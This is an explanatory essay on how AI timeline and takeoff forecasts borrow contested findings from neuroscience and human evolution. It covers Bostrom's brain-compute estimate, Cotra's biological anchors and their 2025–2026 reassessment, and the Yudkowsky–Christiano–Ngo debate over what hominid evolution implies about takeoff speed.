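# How AI forecasters should weigh contested findings borrowed from other sciences

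## What it means to borrow a finding from another science

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) often rely on results from neuroscience, evolutionary biology and the study of animal minds. The human brain is the only working example of human-level intelligence, so forecasters have counted its cells, estimated how fast it computes and asked how it evolved. A *borrowed finding* is an established or claimed result from one science that someone uses as a premise in an argument in another. Neuroscientists and biologists still dispute many of the findings that AI forecasters borrow, and the forecasters can rarely settle these disputes themselves.

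### From a count of neurons to a date

A typical borrowed finding is the number of neurons, or signalling cells, in the human brain. Forecasters now usually cite 86 billion, which neuroscientists still dispute; older work uses 100 billion. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) used the older figure to estimate when computers would match the brain. He assumed that each neuron has 5,000 synapses (the junctions through which neurons signal to one another), that each synapse carries 100 signals a second, and that each signal contains 5 bits. Multiplying all four numbers gives 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which Bostrom wrote as roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second.

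The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second, about 170,000 times too slow to match the higher estimate of the brain's speed. Closing that gap would take a little over 17 doublings, which would bring the date to about 2015 if speed doubled every 12 months, or about 2024 if it doubled every 18. Bostrom treated these dates as the late end of the range. For the early end, he used the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ operations per second, which Moravec had scaled up from the human retina. This gave dates of 2004 to 2008. Bostrom concluded that hardware equal to the brain would probably exist before 2025, and he made a case for superhuman AI within the first third of the century.

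### Timelines and takeoff

Bostrom's result is part of an *AI timeline*, a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, and the level matters as much as the year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) mainly uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Surveys of AI researchers use a harder test, machines that outperform people at every task. In early 2026, the central estimates from prediction markets and from models of computing growth were in the 2030s, while the latest large survey had a median of 2047. The previous survey's median was 2060, according to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

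A *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and "fast" and "slow" refer to its length. Writers use different cutoffs. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, Bostrom in a later book called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. *AI Takeoff*, a reference page on the discussion site LessWrong, counts anything from minutes to months as "hard", the older word for fast, which would include a six-month takeoff that Bostrom would call moderate.

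Some definitions of takeoff measure something different. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Tom Davidson, in work for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, measured the time from AI that can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate all of them, a period that starts well before AI reaches human level. A finding about how quickly human ancestors became clever might therefore bear on Bostrom's interval but have little to do with Christiano's, which depends on how fast an economy can put new abilities to use.

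### Numbers, mechanisms and precedents

The simplest thing to borrow is a number. In 1970 the British mathematician I. J. Good took an estimate of 10¹² neurons in the brain, more than ten times today's figure, assumed that electronics would keep shrinking, and projected an intelligent machine for 1993, give or take ten years. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026), a proposal for building AI models directly into hardware, starts from the brain's roughly 10¹⁴ synapses and suggests that human-level AI may need 10¹⁵ or many more parameters, the adjustable values that a neural network learns in training. *When Brain-inspired AI Meets AGI* (2023) compares the brain's 86 billion neurons with the 175 billion parameters of the language model GPT-3, but warns that parameter count alone does not determine a model's intelligence. Masayoshi Son, the head of SoftBank, said in 2017 that the number of "brain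 cells" in chips would pass the number of neurons in a human brain the following year (Fortune, 2017).

A forecaster can also borrow a mechanism, meaning a claim about how brains work. One popular claim is that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, runs a single learning algorithm throughout. Bostrom relied on a looser version. He thought it plausible that the brain uses very few learning rules, "maybe as few as two or three", and that neuroscientists were close to knowing them. If so, programmers have little left to discover, and the software might follow soon after the hardware. He also considered the opposite possibility, that each mental ability depends on its own complicated inborn wiring, which would make the brain's approach much harder to copy. A mechanism doesn't supply a date by itself, but it makes some step of an argument easier or harder to believe. A one-algorithm cortex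 would lend some support to the "brain in a box in a basement" scenario that *Foom & Doom 1* describes, where a small team with little computing power takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months.

The third kind of borrowed finding is a precedent, where something that happened in nature is taken as evidence that something similar could happen in machines. The usual precedent is human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees are genetically similar but differ enormously in what they can do. According to LessWrong's page, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has used this as a reason to expect a hard takeoff, since it suggests that small improvements to a mind can have large effects. But a precedent like this is a single case, and nobody can rerun it to find out how often the same small change would have produced the same jump.

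### Four questions that run together

Someone who objects to a borrowed finding may be questioning whether it is true, whether the forecaster has reported it faithfully, whether it applies to machines, or whether the forecast would change much if it were false. People often shift from one of these questions to another during a dispute, and answering one does not settle the others.

The neuron count is among the smaller uncertainties in Bostrom's estimate. He assumed 100 signals a second at each synapse. According to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ajeya Cotra assumed about one in her 2020 report for Open Philanthropy on the computation that advanced AI would need. She arrived at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (arithmetic operations per second) for the whole brain, 250 times lower than Bostrom's unrounded figure. AI Impacts, a research group that collects such estimates, at one point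 put the cost of hardware with the brain's computing rate between 2 dollars and 700 billion dollars an hour.

Faithful reporting is a separate problem because most readers of a forecast learn the science through several layers of summary. Joseph Carlsmith surveyed the evidence on the brain's computing rate. Cotra's investigation drew on his analysis, as he noted in a summary published by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), and other writers then summarised Cotra. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, gives her report's 50% date as about 2055, while *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 Astral Codex Ten post, gives 2052. That difference is harmless, but the blog's two accounts of her report also disagree about the total computation in animal brains over evolutionary history, which is less so. The 2022 post puts it at 10⁴¹ FLOP, and the blog's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened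 With Bio Anchors?*, puts it at 10⁴⁵, ten thousand times as much.

A finding can be true and accurately summarized and still tell us nothing about AI. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with a Victorian scientist who wonders when people will build ships that travel through space. The moon travels through space, so he measures it and waits for shipbuilders to reach that size. Even a perfect measurement would not answer his question. The argument of *Physical Foundation Models* has a milder form of the same weakness. The paper allows that human-level AI might take 10¹⁵, 10¹⁸ or even 10²¹ parameters, and that millionfold range comes almost entirely from not knowing how many parameters are equivalent to one synapse. A better synapse count would hardly narrow it. Bostrom's hardware forecast had a related problem. By 2022 a Japanese supercomputer could perform 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about the speed he had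 said was needed and about when he had expected it, yet human-level AI did not arrive with it. One reason is that training a neural network takes vastly more computation than running it afterwards, and the brain's operating speed corresponds only to running.

The last question, whether the forecast depends on the finding, is the one that forecasters can check without knowing any biology. Replace 100 billion neurons with 86 billion in Bostrom's sum and his dates move by three or four months. The reason is that computing power grows exponentially. If it doubles every *d* years and the estimate of what the brain does is wrong by a factor *k*, then

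shift in the date = *d* × log₂ *k*

A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, which is why Bostrom said it would shift the date by "three to five years". Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) has an imaginary Moravec make the same defence, that even two tenfold errors in the same direction would shift the date by only about seven years. The arithmetic is right, but the defence works only for modest errors. Carlsmith's range for the brain runs from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and computing power would take 13 years to grow by that much at Bostrom's faster doubling time and 20 at his slower one.

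Sometimes a forecast is more sensitive to its other assumptions than to the biology it borrows. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) discusses another group's model with 33 parameters, one of which could by itself move the arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. That parameter concerns whether the length of task that AI can complete is growing faster than exponentially, which has nothing to do with brains. Astral Codex Ten's retrospective likewise traces most of the error in Cotra's timeline to her estimate of how fast algorithms improve. But the logarithm doesn't reduce the effect of errors in borrowed mechanisms and precedents. If an argument for fast takeoff rests on the chimpanzee comparison and the comparison fails, the argument loses its support rather than shifting by a few years.

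### Weighing evidence

Bayes' rule is the standard arithmetic for changing a belief in response to evidence. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds on a hypothesis before the evidence comes in, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a forecaster gives a fast AI takeoff a probability of 50%, so the prior odds are 1:1. The forecaster then learns that small genetic changes made humans far more capable than chimpanzees, and judges that this had a 60% chance of being true if takeoff will be fast and a 20% chance if it won't. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the posterior odds are 3:1 and the probability of a fast takeoff rises to 75%.

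The ratio of 3 in this example is a judgement, and most of the disagreement about borrowed findings is about that number. Someone who thinks human evolution has no bearing on machines will put it at 1, which leaves the odds unchanged however firmly biologists have established the finding. The forecaster also usually has only a report that the finding exists. Such reports can appear even when the finding is wrong, which brings the ratio closer to 1.

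How much to discount a borrowed finding depends partly on how reliable the source field is, and three statistical terms help in judging that. A *replication* tests an earlier claim with new evidence, for instance when a second laboratory repeats an experiment on new animals. *Statistical power* is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists; at 20% power, four studies in five would miss it. The *exaggeration factor*, which statisticians also call Type M error (M for magnitude), is how much statistically significant results overstate the true effect on average. It grows as power falls, because a low-powered study reaches significance mostly when chance has inflated its result. At 17% power, significant results overstate the effect by a factor of about two and a half. A forecaster who borrows a striking effect from a small study should therefore expect the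 true effect to be smaller, even if the study was done properly.

### Three views of how much biology should count

Cotra and Karnofsky hold that biological quantities, though rough, are the best available starting point for timelines. A second view is that brains and human evolution are informative mainly about takeoff, because they provide mechanisms and precedents, whether or not anyone can derive a date from them. A third view is that biology deserves little weight, because machines may reach the same abilities by a different route and with a different amount of computation. One person can hold parts of more than one view. Yudkowsky, for example, rejects dates derived from the brain's computing rate but has also used the chimpanzee comparison to argue for a fast takeoff.

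## The case for forecasting from biological quantities

When Ajeya Cotra wrote her report in 2020, nobody had an advanced AI to measure. Forecasters could poll researchers or extrapolate from systems still far below human ability, but the brain was the only working example of the kind of intelligence whose arrival they were trying to predict. Starting from the brain assumes only that it shows some finite amount of computation is enough, and that a rough estimate of that amount is better than none, even if machines don't think the way brains do. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, compared the exercise to planning a brick bridge when you know of only one. You can count the bricks in the old bridge and know that that many would be enough, though a cleverer engineer might need far fewer.

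Forecasters had used the brain this way for decades, with uneven results. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040. In about 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s. All three compared the brain's running speed with that of computers. The usual objection was that fast hardware is useless without the right software. Cotra asked instead how much computation it would take to *train* a system with the brain's abilities. This partly answers the objection, because training produces software that nobody knows how to write by hand.

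Karnofsky favoured Cotra's method but trusted it less than climate modelling, which experts have worked on for decades. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful. He thought a tenfold error in an estimate about the brain mattered less than whether the plausible computing requirements, including some extreme ones, could be met this century.

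### How fast the brain computes

Cotra took her figure for the brain from Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, who consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He tried four methods and put most weight on one that counts the brain's signals. These are brief electrical pulses called spikes, and each one travels to many synapses. Carlsmith multiplied three quantities:

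synapses (10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵) × spikes per second (0.1 to 1) × FLOP per spike at each synapse (1 to 100) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

A simple model of how an arriving spike affects the next neuron needs only one operation, so the allowance of 100 leaves room for complications. Carlsmith also allowed between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron for working out whether it fires, which gives the same range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s across 10¹¹ neurons. He thought learning would plausibly fit within that range too, though he was less sure of this. The brain's other signals, such as slower chemical ones, probably add little to the total.

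Dendrites could make this estimate too low. They are the branching arms on which a neuron receives most of its signals, and they may do some calculation of their own before the neuron fires. Carlsmith's estimate allows for simple versions of this. But Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) trained a deep neural network to imitate a single neuron, and using a network of that kind for every neuron could take about ten billion FLOP/s per neuron, or 10²¹ FLOP/s in total, which is ten thousand times the top of Carlsmith's range. The brain's abilities may not require that much, because a network can use more computation than it needs to imitate a neuron.

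Carlsmith's other methods gave his range limited support. One starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can roughly do, then scales up to the whole brain. From image classifiers and the visual cortex, he got between 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, using two inputs he called "very made-up". Neural networks that predict the retina's output gave higher figures, from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Another method calculates how many operations an ideal computer could perform on the brain's 20 watts, which gives a ceiling of around 10²¹ or a little more under standard assumptions. The last method is based on how fast the brain moves information, and Carlsmith did not vet the estimates it produced.

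In a 2020 report, Joe Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required at under 10%. He also warned that the experts he consulted may have favoured low estimates, and that he had not examined how reliable published neuroscience is.

### The six anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated the computation needed to train *transformative AI*, which she defined roughly as AI that would speed up world economic growth tenfold. She didn't know which biological quantity was the right guide, so she used six and gave each a probability. All her estimates assume the algorithms of 2020.

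| Anchor | Biological premise | Median FLOP to train | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes roughly what one brain computes while growing up, with an allowance for inefficiency | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | The system computes about ten times as fast as a brain and gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | The system has that same speed, but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
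| Neural network, medium horizon | As for the short horizon, with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | As for the short horizon, with feedback after months or years, as in natural selection | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all animal brains performed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | Even the evolution anchor is too low | no estimate | 10% |

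The three neural-network anchors carry 65% of the weight between them, and all use one formula:

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^α

Here *F* is how much computation the system does per second when running at human speed. Cotra started from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain and added a factor of ten in case engineered systems are less efficient than the brain, giving 10¹⁶. *P* is the number of parameters, which she estimated at about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. She based this on the amount of computation existing neural networks do per parameter, which is fairly steady. *K* × *P*^α is the number of training examples. She took this formula from machine learning, with *K* about 1,700 and α about 0.8, so a system with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many examples.

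*H*, the horizon, is how long the system must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. It is about a second for predicting the next word and might be years for running a company. With a horizon of one year, or about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, multiplying the central values gives roughly 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP. Cotra used a wide distribution for most of the inputs and got a median of about 10³⁸ FLOP.

Cotra was most uncertain about the horizon, meaning how long each training example takes. The argument for a long horizon came from biology. People learn new skills from far less experience than neural networks do, and she guessed that natural selection had produced this ability over many generations, with in effect one piece of feedback per generation. If AI developers had to select for the same ability, each example might take months or years. But she saw several ways around this. People can approve or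 reject a system's steps as it goes, and skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 trained with a horizon of about two minutes but beat strong players at games of about 20 minutes. Cotra ended up favouring the medium horizon.

An error in the brain's computing rate, *F*, would affect Cotra's forecast more than Moravec's. Raising *F* tenfold also raises the number of parameters, and therefore the number of training examples, so Cotra estimated that training computation would rise about a hundredfold. If the dendrite estimate of 10²¹ FLOP/s were right, the neural-network anchors would rise by a factor of around 10¹², and even the short-horizon anchor would require more computation than she had estimated for the whole of evolution.

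The genome anchor starts from the observation that evolution searched through possible genomes rather than possible brains. Genomes are much smaller, and the human one holds about 750 million bytes. If engineers could do the same, they would need to train only that many parameters, though still with horizons of years. Cotra doubted that anyone could quickly find such a compact design. She also pointed out that, if this anchor were right, training a system to learn new video games as fast as a person does should have cost a little over $2 million in 2020, and nobody had done it.

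For the lifetime anchor, she multiplied 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by a billion seconds, about 32 years, and got 10²⁴ FLOP. But leading systems already needed far more experience than a person gets. GPT-3 had been trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft system, had played for 10,000 lifetimes. Babies are also born with some useful expectations about faces and objects. For these reasons she moved the median up a thousandfold, "somewhat arbitrarily" in her words, to 10²⁷. AlphaStar had used about 10²³ FLOP. She expected that if slightly more were enough for transformative AI, some company would already have built it, so she ruled out the lowest values, which raised the median to 10²⁸.

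Her evolution estimate is much cruder. Nervous systems have existed for about 600 million years, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. She treated the typical ancestor as something like a nematode, a tiny worm, and assumed that 10²¹ were alive at any time, each performing about 10,000 FLOP/s. That gives 10²⁵ FLOP/s across the population and 10⁴¹ FLOP over the whole period. One later summary gives 10⁴⁵, which does not match her report. She regarded 10⁴¹ as close to a ceiling, because machines had already learned to recognise objects with vastly less computation than animals took to evolve the ability. She estimated that all of AlphaStar's training used less computation than one second of evolution.

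Cotra acknowledged that the weights were matters of judgement. She gave the long-horizon anchor and those requiring less compute a combined probability of 80%, but thought someone else could reasonably put it closer to one third.

### From computation to a date

The anchors give the cost of a training run, but forecasting a date also requires estimating when somebody could pay for it. At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, which Cotra considered optimistic for 2020, the medium-horizon run would have cost 300,000 trillion dollars. Karnofsky expected that AI companies might eventually spend a trillion dollars or more on a single run. The cost would have to halve about 18 times to fall to a trillion dollars.

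Cotra projected three trends: the price of computation, the amount developers would spend, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computation needed. The probability of transformative AI by any year is the share of her weighted distribution that falls below the amount of computation developers could afford. She assumed that if the requirement was higher than even the evolution anchor, transformative AI would not arrive this century. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, noted in a guide to the framework that this approach treats computation as the key bottleneck.

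The method gave a probability of about 10% by the early 2030s, 50% by the early 2050s and 80% by 2100. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky called the method the largest input to his own timelines apart from trust in other people's views, and disagreed with Yudkowsky's objections to it.

The date depended mostly on one of the six anchors, so they don't amount to six separate pieces of evidence for it. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, reported in 2026 that removing every anchor except the medium horizon hardly changes the forecast, because the high and low ones roughly cancel out. The lifetime and evolution anchors widened the range of dates but did little to move its centre.

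### How the forecast fared

By 2022 Cotra had moved her own median earlier, to 2040. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a revised version of her model in which AI speeds up AI research before it can do everything people can. According to Alexander, this shifted the median from 2053 to 2043.

Then in 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with what Epoch AI had since measured. The important quantity was *effective compute*, the computation used in training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. In Alexander's account, Cotra and Davidson had expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, and it actually grew about 10.7-fold. Over five years that is the difference between a 600-fold increase and one of about 140,000-fold. (The default settings of Davidson's interactive model implied only about 2.5-fold growth, and Epoch's rounded estimates give about 12-fold, so on those figures the gap is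 wider still.)

Most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and the price of computation, but they expected algorithms to become 1.3 times as efficient each year, and the measured figure was about 3. This accounts for roughly three-quarters of the shortfall in Alexander's figures, counted in doublings.

Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They retrained six image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019 and recorded how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less than AlexNet had, so the computation required had halved about every 16 months, which is 1.7-fold progress a year.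 Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't aim at it directly as they can at a narrow benchmark. Later work found that the measured pace can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet had become an easy one. Her adjustment was in the wrong direction, but even the paper's unadjusted figure was far below threefold a year.

Alexander concluded that the strange-looking biological part of the model had held up and that an ordinary input had made the date wrong. Much of this is right, but Crox's recalculation supports the anchors less than Alexander's summary suggests. Using Epoch's growth rates moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also replaced Davidson's assumed training requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP, which was in line with Cotra's anchors, with 2 × 10³². He derived the new figure from a guess that 2024 systems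 could do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. That change alone moved the date to 2032, further than the growth rates had. The two changes together gave late 2028, and the average of his scenarios was 2030.

The claim that biology was not to blame is only partly established. The error in algorithmic progress has been measured, but it is still unknown whether the anchors were also too high, because Crox's lower requirement depends on his guess of 2.5%.

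The anchors have hardly been tested. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020, and at 10.7-fold growth a year the largest training runs of 2026 would be equivalent to around 10²⁹ FLOP at 2020 efficiency. That is above the median for the lifetime anchor, yet world economic growth has not sped up tenfold, which counts somewhat against an anchor that Cotra already thought unlikely. The 2026 figure is still only about a hundredth of the median for the short-horizon anchor.

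Alexander treats two kinds of horizon as one when he considers the short-horizon anchor refuted because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours. His figures, from the evaluator METR, measure the length of tasks that a finished system can complete, while Cotra's horizon is the time a system must act during training before it gets useful feedback. A system trained mostly on short steps may be able to do long tasks, as Cotra herself suggested. If anything, success at hour-long tasks is mild evidence that long training horizons are less necessary than she feared.

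The growth rates were the easier part to check. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's assumptions with those of superforecasters, people with strong prediction records, who had taken part in a forecasting tournament. The questions it could match to her model concerned hardware prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency, all of which someone can look up a few years later. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, noticed that she had given the training requirement a distribution spanning many orders of magnitude, but used single values for the rate of algorithmic progress and for how quickly computation gets cheaper. He thought this made the whole forecast overconfident. The forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026.

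## The case for learning about takeoff from brains and human evolution

Cotra used biology to estimate an amount of computation. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called it "entirely pointless" to predict AI by adding up computing power, because better algorithms change what the same hardware can do. He still relied heavily on biology to study whether a mind becomes harder to improve as it gets smarter, since human evolution is the only process that has taken minds to the human level.

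If each improvement is much harder than the last, AI progress should slow as it approaches human ability. If not, AI that helps design its successors could advance rapidly. Either outcome is compatible with almost any arrival date for human-level AI.

### The hominid argument

Yudkowsky explained the stakes by comparing AI to the first nuclear reactor. Each neutron in a reactor leads, on average, to *k* further neutrons. The reaction grows if *k* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Enrico Fermi's team ran their reactor in Chicago in 1942 at *k* = 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released after a delay. Had the other neutrons alone brought *k* to 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. For AI, *k* stands for how much further improvement each improvement makes possible, and the delay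 is the time it takes to put an improvement to use.

The reactor was only an illustration. Yudkowsky's evidence that *k* could be well above 1 came from hominids, meaning humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Over about five million years, hominid brains grew about fourfold and hominids became far more capable, with no sign that each advance took much longer than the one before. (Borrowed from the study of human fossils.)
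2. Natural selection worked in much the same way throughout, and it is a slow, blind way to improve a design. (Borrowed from evolutionary genetics.)
3. So even a crude process can keep making minds better without ever-increasing effort. (Inferred from 1 and 2.)
4. Engineers should find such improvements no harder than natural selection did, and the difficulty is unlikely to shoot up just past the human level. (An assumption about machines.)
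5. Hominids could not use their intelligence to redesign their own brains, but an AI could redesign itself. (Another assumption about machines.)
6. So once an AI can make substantial improvements to itself, it should improve very fast.

Nobody can test an extinct species, so the claim about the pace of hominid progress is partly a judgement by eye. In Yudkowsky's example, *Australopithecus* took 3.2 million years to become *Homo erectus*, which took another 1.8 million to become modern humans. He recognised that these intervals prove little on their own, because fossil hunters did not name species at equal steps of ability. He relied instead on tools, campfires, throat shapes and a graph of brain size, which to him "just sort of look linear" or slightly faster than linear. He also argued that if returns had diminished sharply, other species should have nearly caught up with humans. Millions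 of species are poisonous and none is far ahead of the others, but humans are far ahead of every other species in thinking.

A more technical objection is that selection may have come to focus on brains. If it acted a thousand times more strongly on them in the last two million years, a steady pace of progress could conceal steeply falling returns. Yudkowsky agreed that the pressure had probably increased, perhaps by a lot, and so he did not claim that each mutation brought *more* than the last. But he argued that population genetics limits how far the returns could have fallen. If a mutation gives its bearers a fitness advantage *s* in a population of *N*, then approximately

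chance of spreading to everyone = 2*s*

generations needed = 2 ln(*N*) / *s*

In a population of 500,000, a mutation that gives a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations to do so. With a 0.3% advantage, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to about 8,750 generations, or 175,000 years at 20 years per generation. So if improvements to the brain had come to give almost no advantage, evolution would have more or less stopped producing them.

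The formula measures fitness, though, and the argument about AI needs a measure of intelligence. If everyone wants to mate with whoever seems cleverest, a tiny difference in cleverness can bring a large advantage in offspring. Yudkowsky accepted that such sexual selection would weaken the inference, but he thought it took a "baroque interpretation" of the record to find diminishing returns. That seems too confident, because ability has to be inferred from a few bones and tools.

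### What growing brains can show

The most original part of Yudkowsky's case is about energy. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, which could otherwise go to muscles, immune defences or children. If a little more energy did much more good in the immune system than in the brain, selection would move it there. Over time, the last bit of energy spent on each organ should therefore bring roughly the same benefit.

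Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work on 19% of the body's energy. If extra thinking brings little benefit, perhaps because hominids can already outwit deer, the brain should shrink and leave the saved energy for other organs. But hominid brains grew, so Yudkowsky inferred that better mental algorithms had raised the marginal fitness return on additional brain tissue. This resembles the Jevons paradox in economics. When lighting becomes more efficient, people may buy so much more of it that they spend more on lighting overall.

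The inference is sound but limited, because something other than better algorithms could also have made a large brain more valuable. According to Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Robin Dunbar's work suggests that hominid brains grew to cope with larger social groups. If so, thinking became more valuable because life became more complicated, and brain growth is weaker evidence of how easily a mind can improve.

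Yudkowsky drew only modest conclusions about hardware from the fourfold growth in hominid brain size. It refutes the idea that smarter minds always need exponentially more hardware, since hominids became smarter without a hundredfold increase. But it does not show how much smarter a brain becomes when it doubles in size and nothing else changes. The evidence also gets weaker around the human level, where forecasters most need it. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, and Yudkowsky thought there had been no strong recent pressure for bigger ones. He allowed that returns on brain size, or on cognition itself, might have levelled off by then. So rising returns up to the human level are at best indirect evidence about returns above it.

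Applying any of this to machines requires assuming that engineers face an easier version of the problems evolution faced. Yudkowsky had good reasons for assuming this. Engineers can plan ahead and hold a whole design in mind, which is how they arrived at the freely rotating wheel, something evolution has produced only a handful of times. He said he would be astonished if researchers took 80 years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and another 90 to reach the level of modern humans. Humans and apes share most of their brain architecture, so anyone who could build an AI at the level of an ape should be close to building one at the level of a human.

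He added that if it did happen, somebody must have matched *Homo erectus* by methods quite unlike those of a hominid brain. Modern AI is closer to that exception than to the expected route. Language models write essays and prove theorems without first learning to move around as well as an ape does, so the gap between two hominids is a poor guide to the gap between two models.

### Whether evolution was selecting for the right thing

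Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that the jump in human abilities was sudden because evolution had not been selecting for what humans turned out to be good at. Chimpanzees compete over food, mates and rank, but they aren't selected directly for designing tools, doing science or building up a culture. A small change might therefore make them much better at these things. AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems and keep checking whether they have them. Christiano therefore expected the usefulness of AI to increase much more smoothly, with slightly worse versions of any powerful AI arriving first and already transforming the economy.

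He also explained why evolution would be slow to select for culture. Selection acts mainly on individuals, and it can't favor a trait for benefits that come only later. A group gains enormously when its members pass on what they know, but the member who teaches may gain almost nothing.

Christiano added a Bayesian point that limits how much anyone can learn from the human case. Suppose that a forecaster would have given his story a 25% chance before hearing about human evolution, whichever way takeoff goes, and that the story makes a sudden jump practically certain. Then the jump had at least a 25% chance of happening even if AI takeoff will be slow. It can't have had more than a 100% chance if takeoff will be fast. So

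likelihood ratio for fast takeoff ≤ 1 / prior probability of the story

which here is 4. Starting from even odds, the human jump could raise the probability of fast takeoff to 80% at most. If the story had only a 5% chance in advance, the limit would be 20 and the jump could be very strong evidence.

Yudkowsky replied in a 2021 exchange with Christiano that explanations built to excuse awkward data often deserve low priors. He mainly argued that the jump is informative whatever evolution was selecting for, because it shows that a fairly small addition to a chimpanzee-like brain can produce something that copes with thousands of unfamiliar problems. Designs with that property therefore exist, and AI researchers might stumble on one too. He conceded that the path to generality should look at least somewhat different when people are aiming for it. That concession matters because such a design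 could exist without researchers reaching it suddenly.

Ngo accepted much of Christiano's argument but doubted both of its halves. He gave a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and only a 30% chance that humans will continually pursue all the simple but powerful improvements to AI. One worry about animals was that culture may be nearly useless until other abilities are in place. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, a chain of learners lasts about 10 links on average, and at 95% it lasts about 20. A modest gain in memory or attention could therefore abruptly increase what a group can preserve, even if selection had favoured culture all along.

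Ngo pointed out that human researchers overlook things for years. The field dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's *Perceptrons*, even as computing power kept getting cheaper. Developers also optimise for what they can measure. They trained GPT-3 to predict text and hoped that broader abilities would follow, which is similar to how evolution selected for survival and produced a species that can do science.

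Rohin Shah, in the discussion beneath *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, thought this missed the point. Christiano's argument requires only that people select for something different from what evolution selected for, not that they be cleverer than evolution. Shah imagined a physicist who takes up abstract algebra late and learns it quickly thanks to years of physics. The progress looks like a sudden leap if measured by algebra alone, but the physicist had been working on something else. Another commenter multiplied Ngo's two figures to get a 15% chance that Christiano was right, and asked why that had moved Ngo only slightly towards fast takeoff. Ngo replied that they were so deep in a dispute about a dispute that he was no longer confident he was arguing about the right thing. Commenters also disagreed about which answer to the chimpanzee question would favour a fast takeoff.

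Christiano's reply deserves a good deal of weight, but it predicts smooth progress only in abilities that developers measure and train for. An ability nobody was testing could still appear abruptly.

### Culture and shared knowledge

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes the human jump in capability to the easing of a single bottleneck. Nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only its genes, which change very slowly, reach the next generation. Once humans could pass on some of what they had learned, knowledge began to accumulate at the speed of learning rather than of genetic change.

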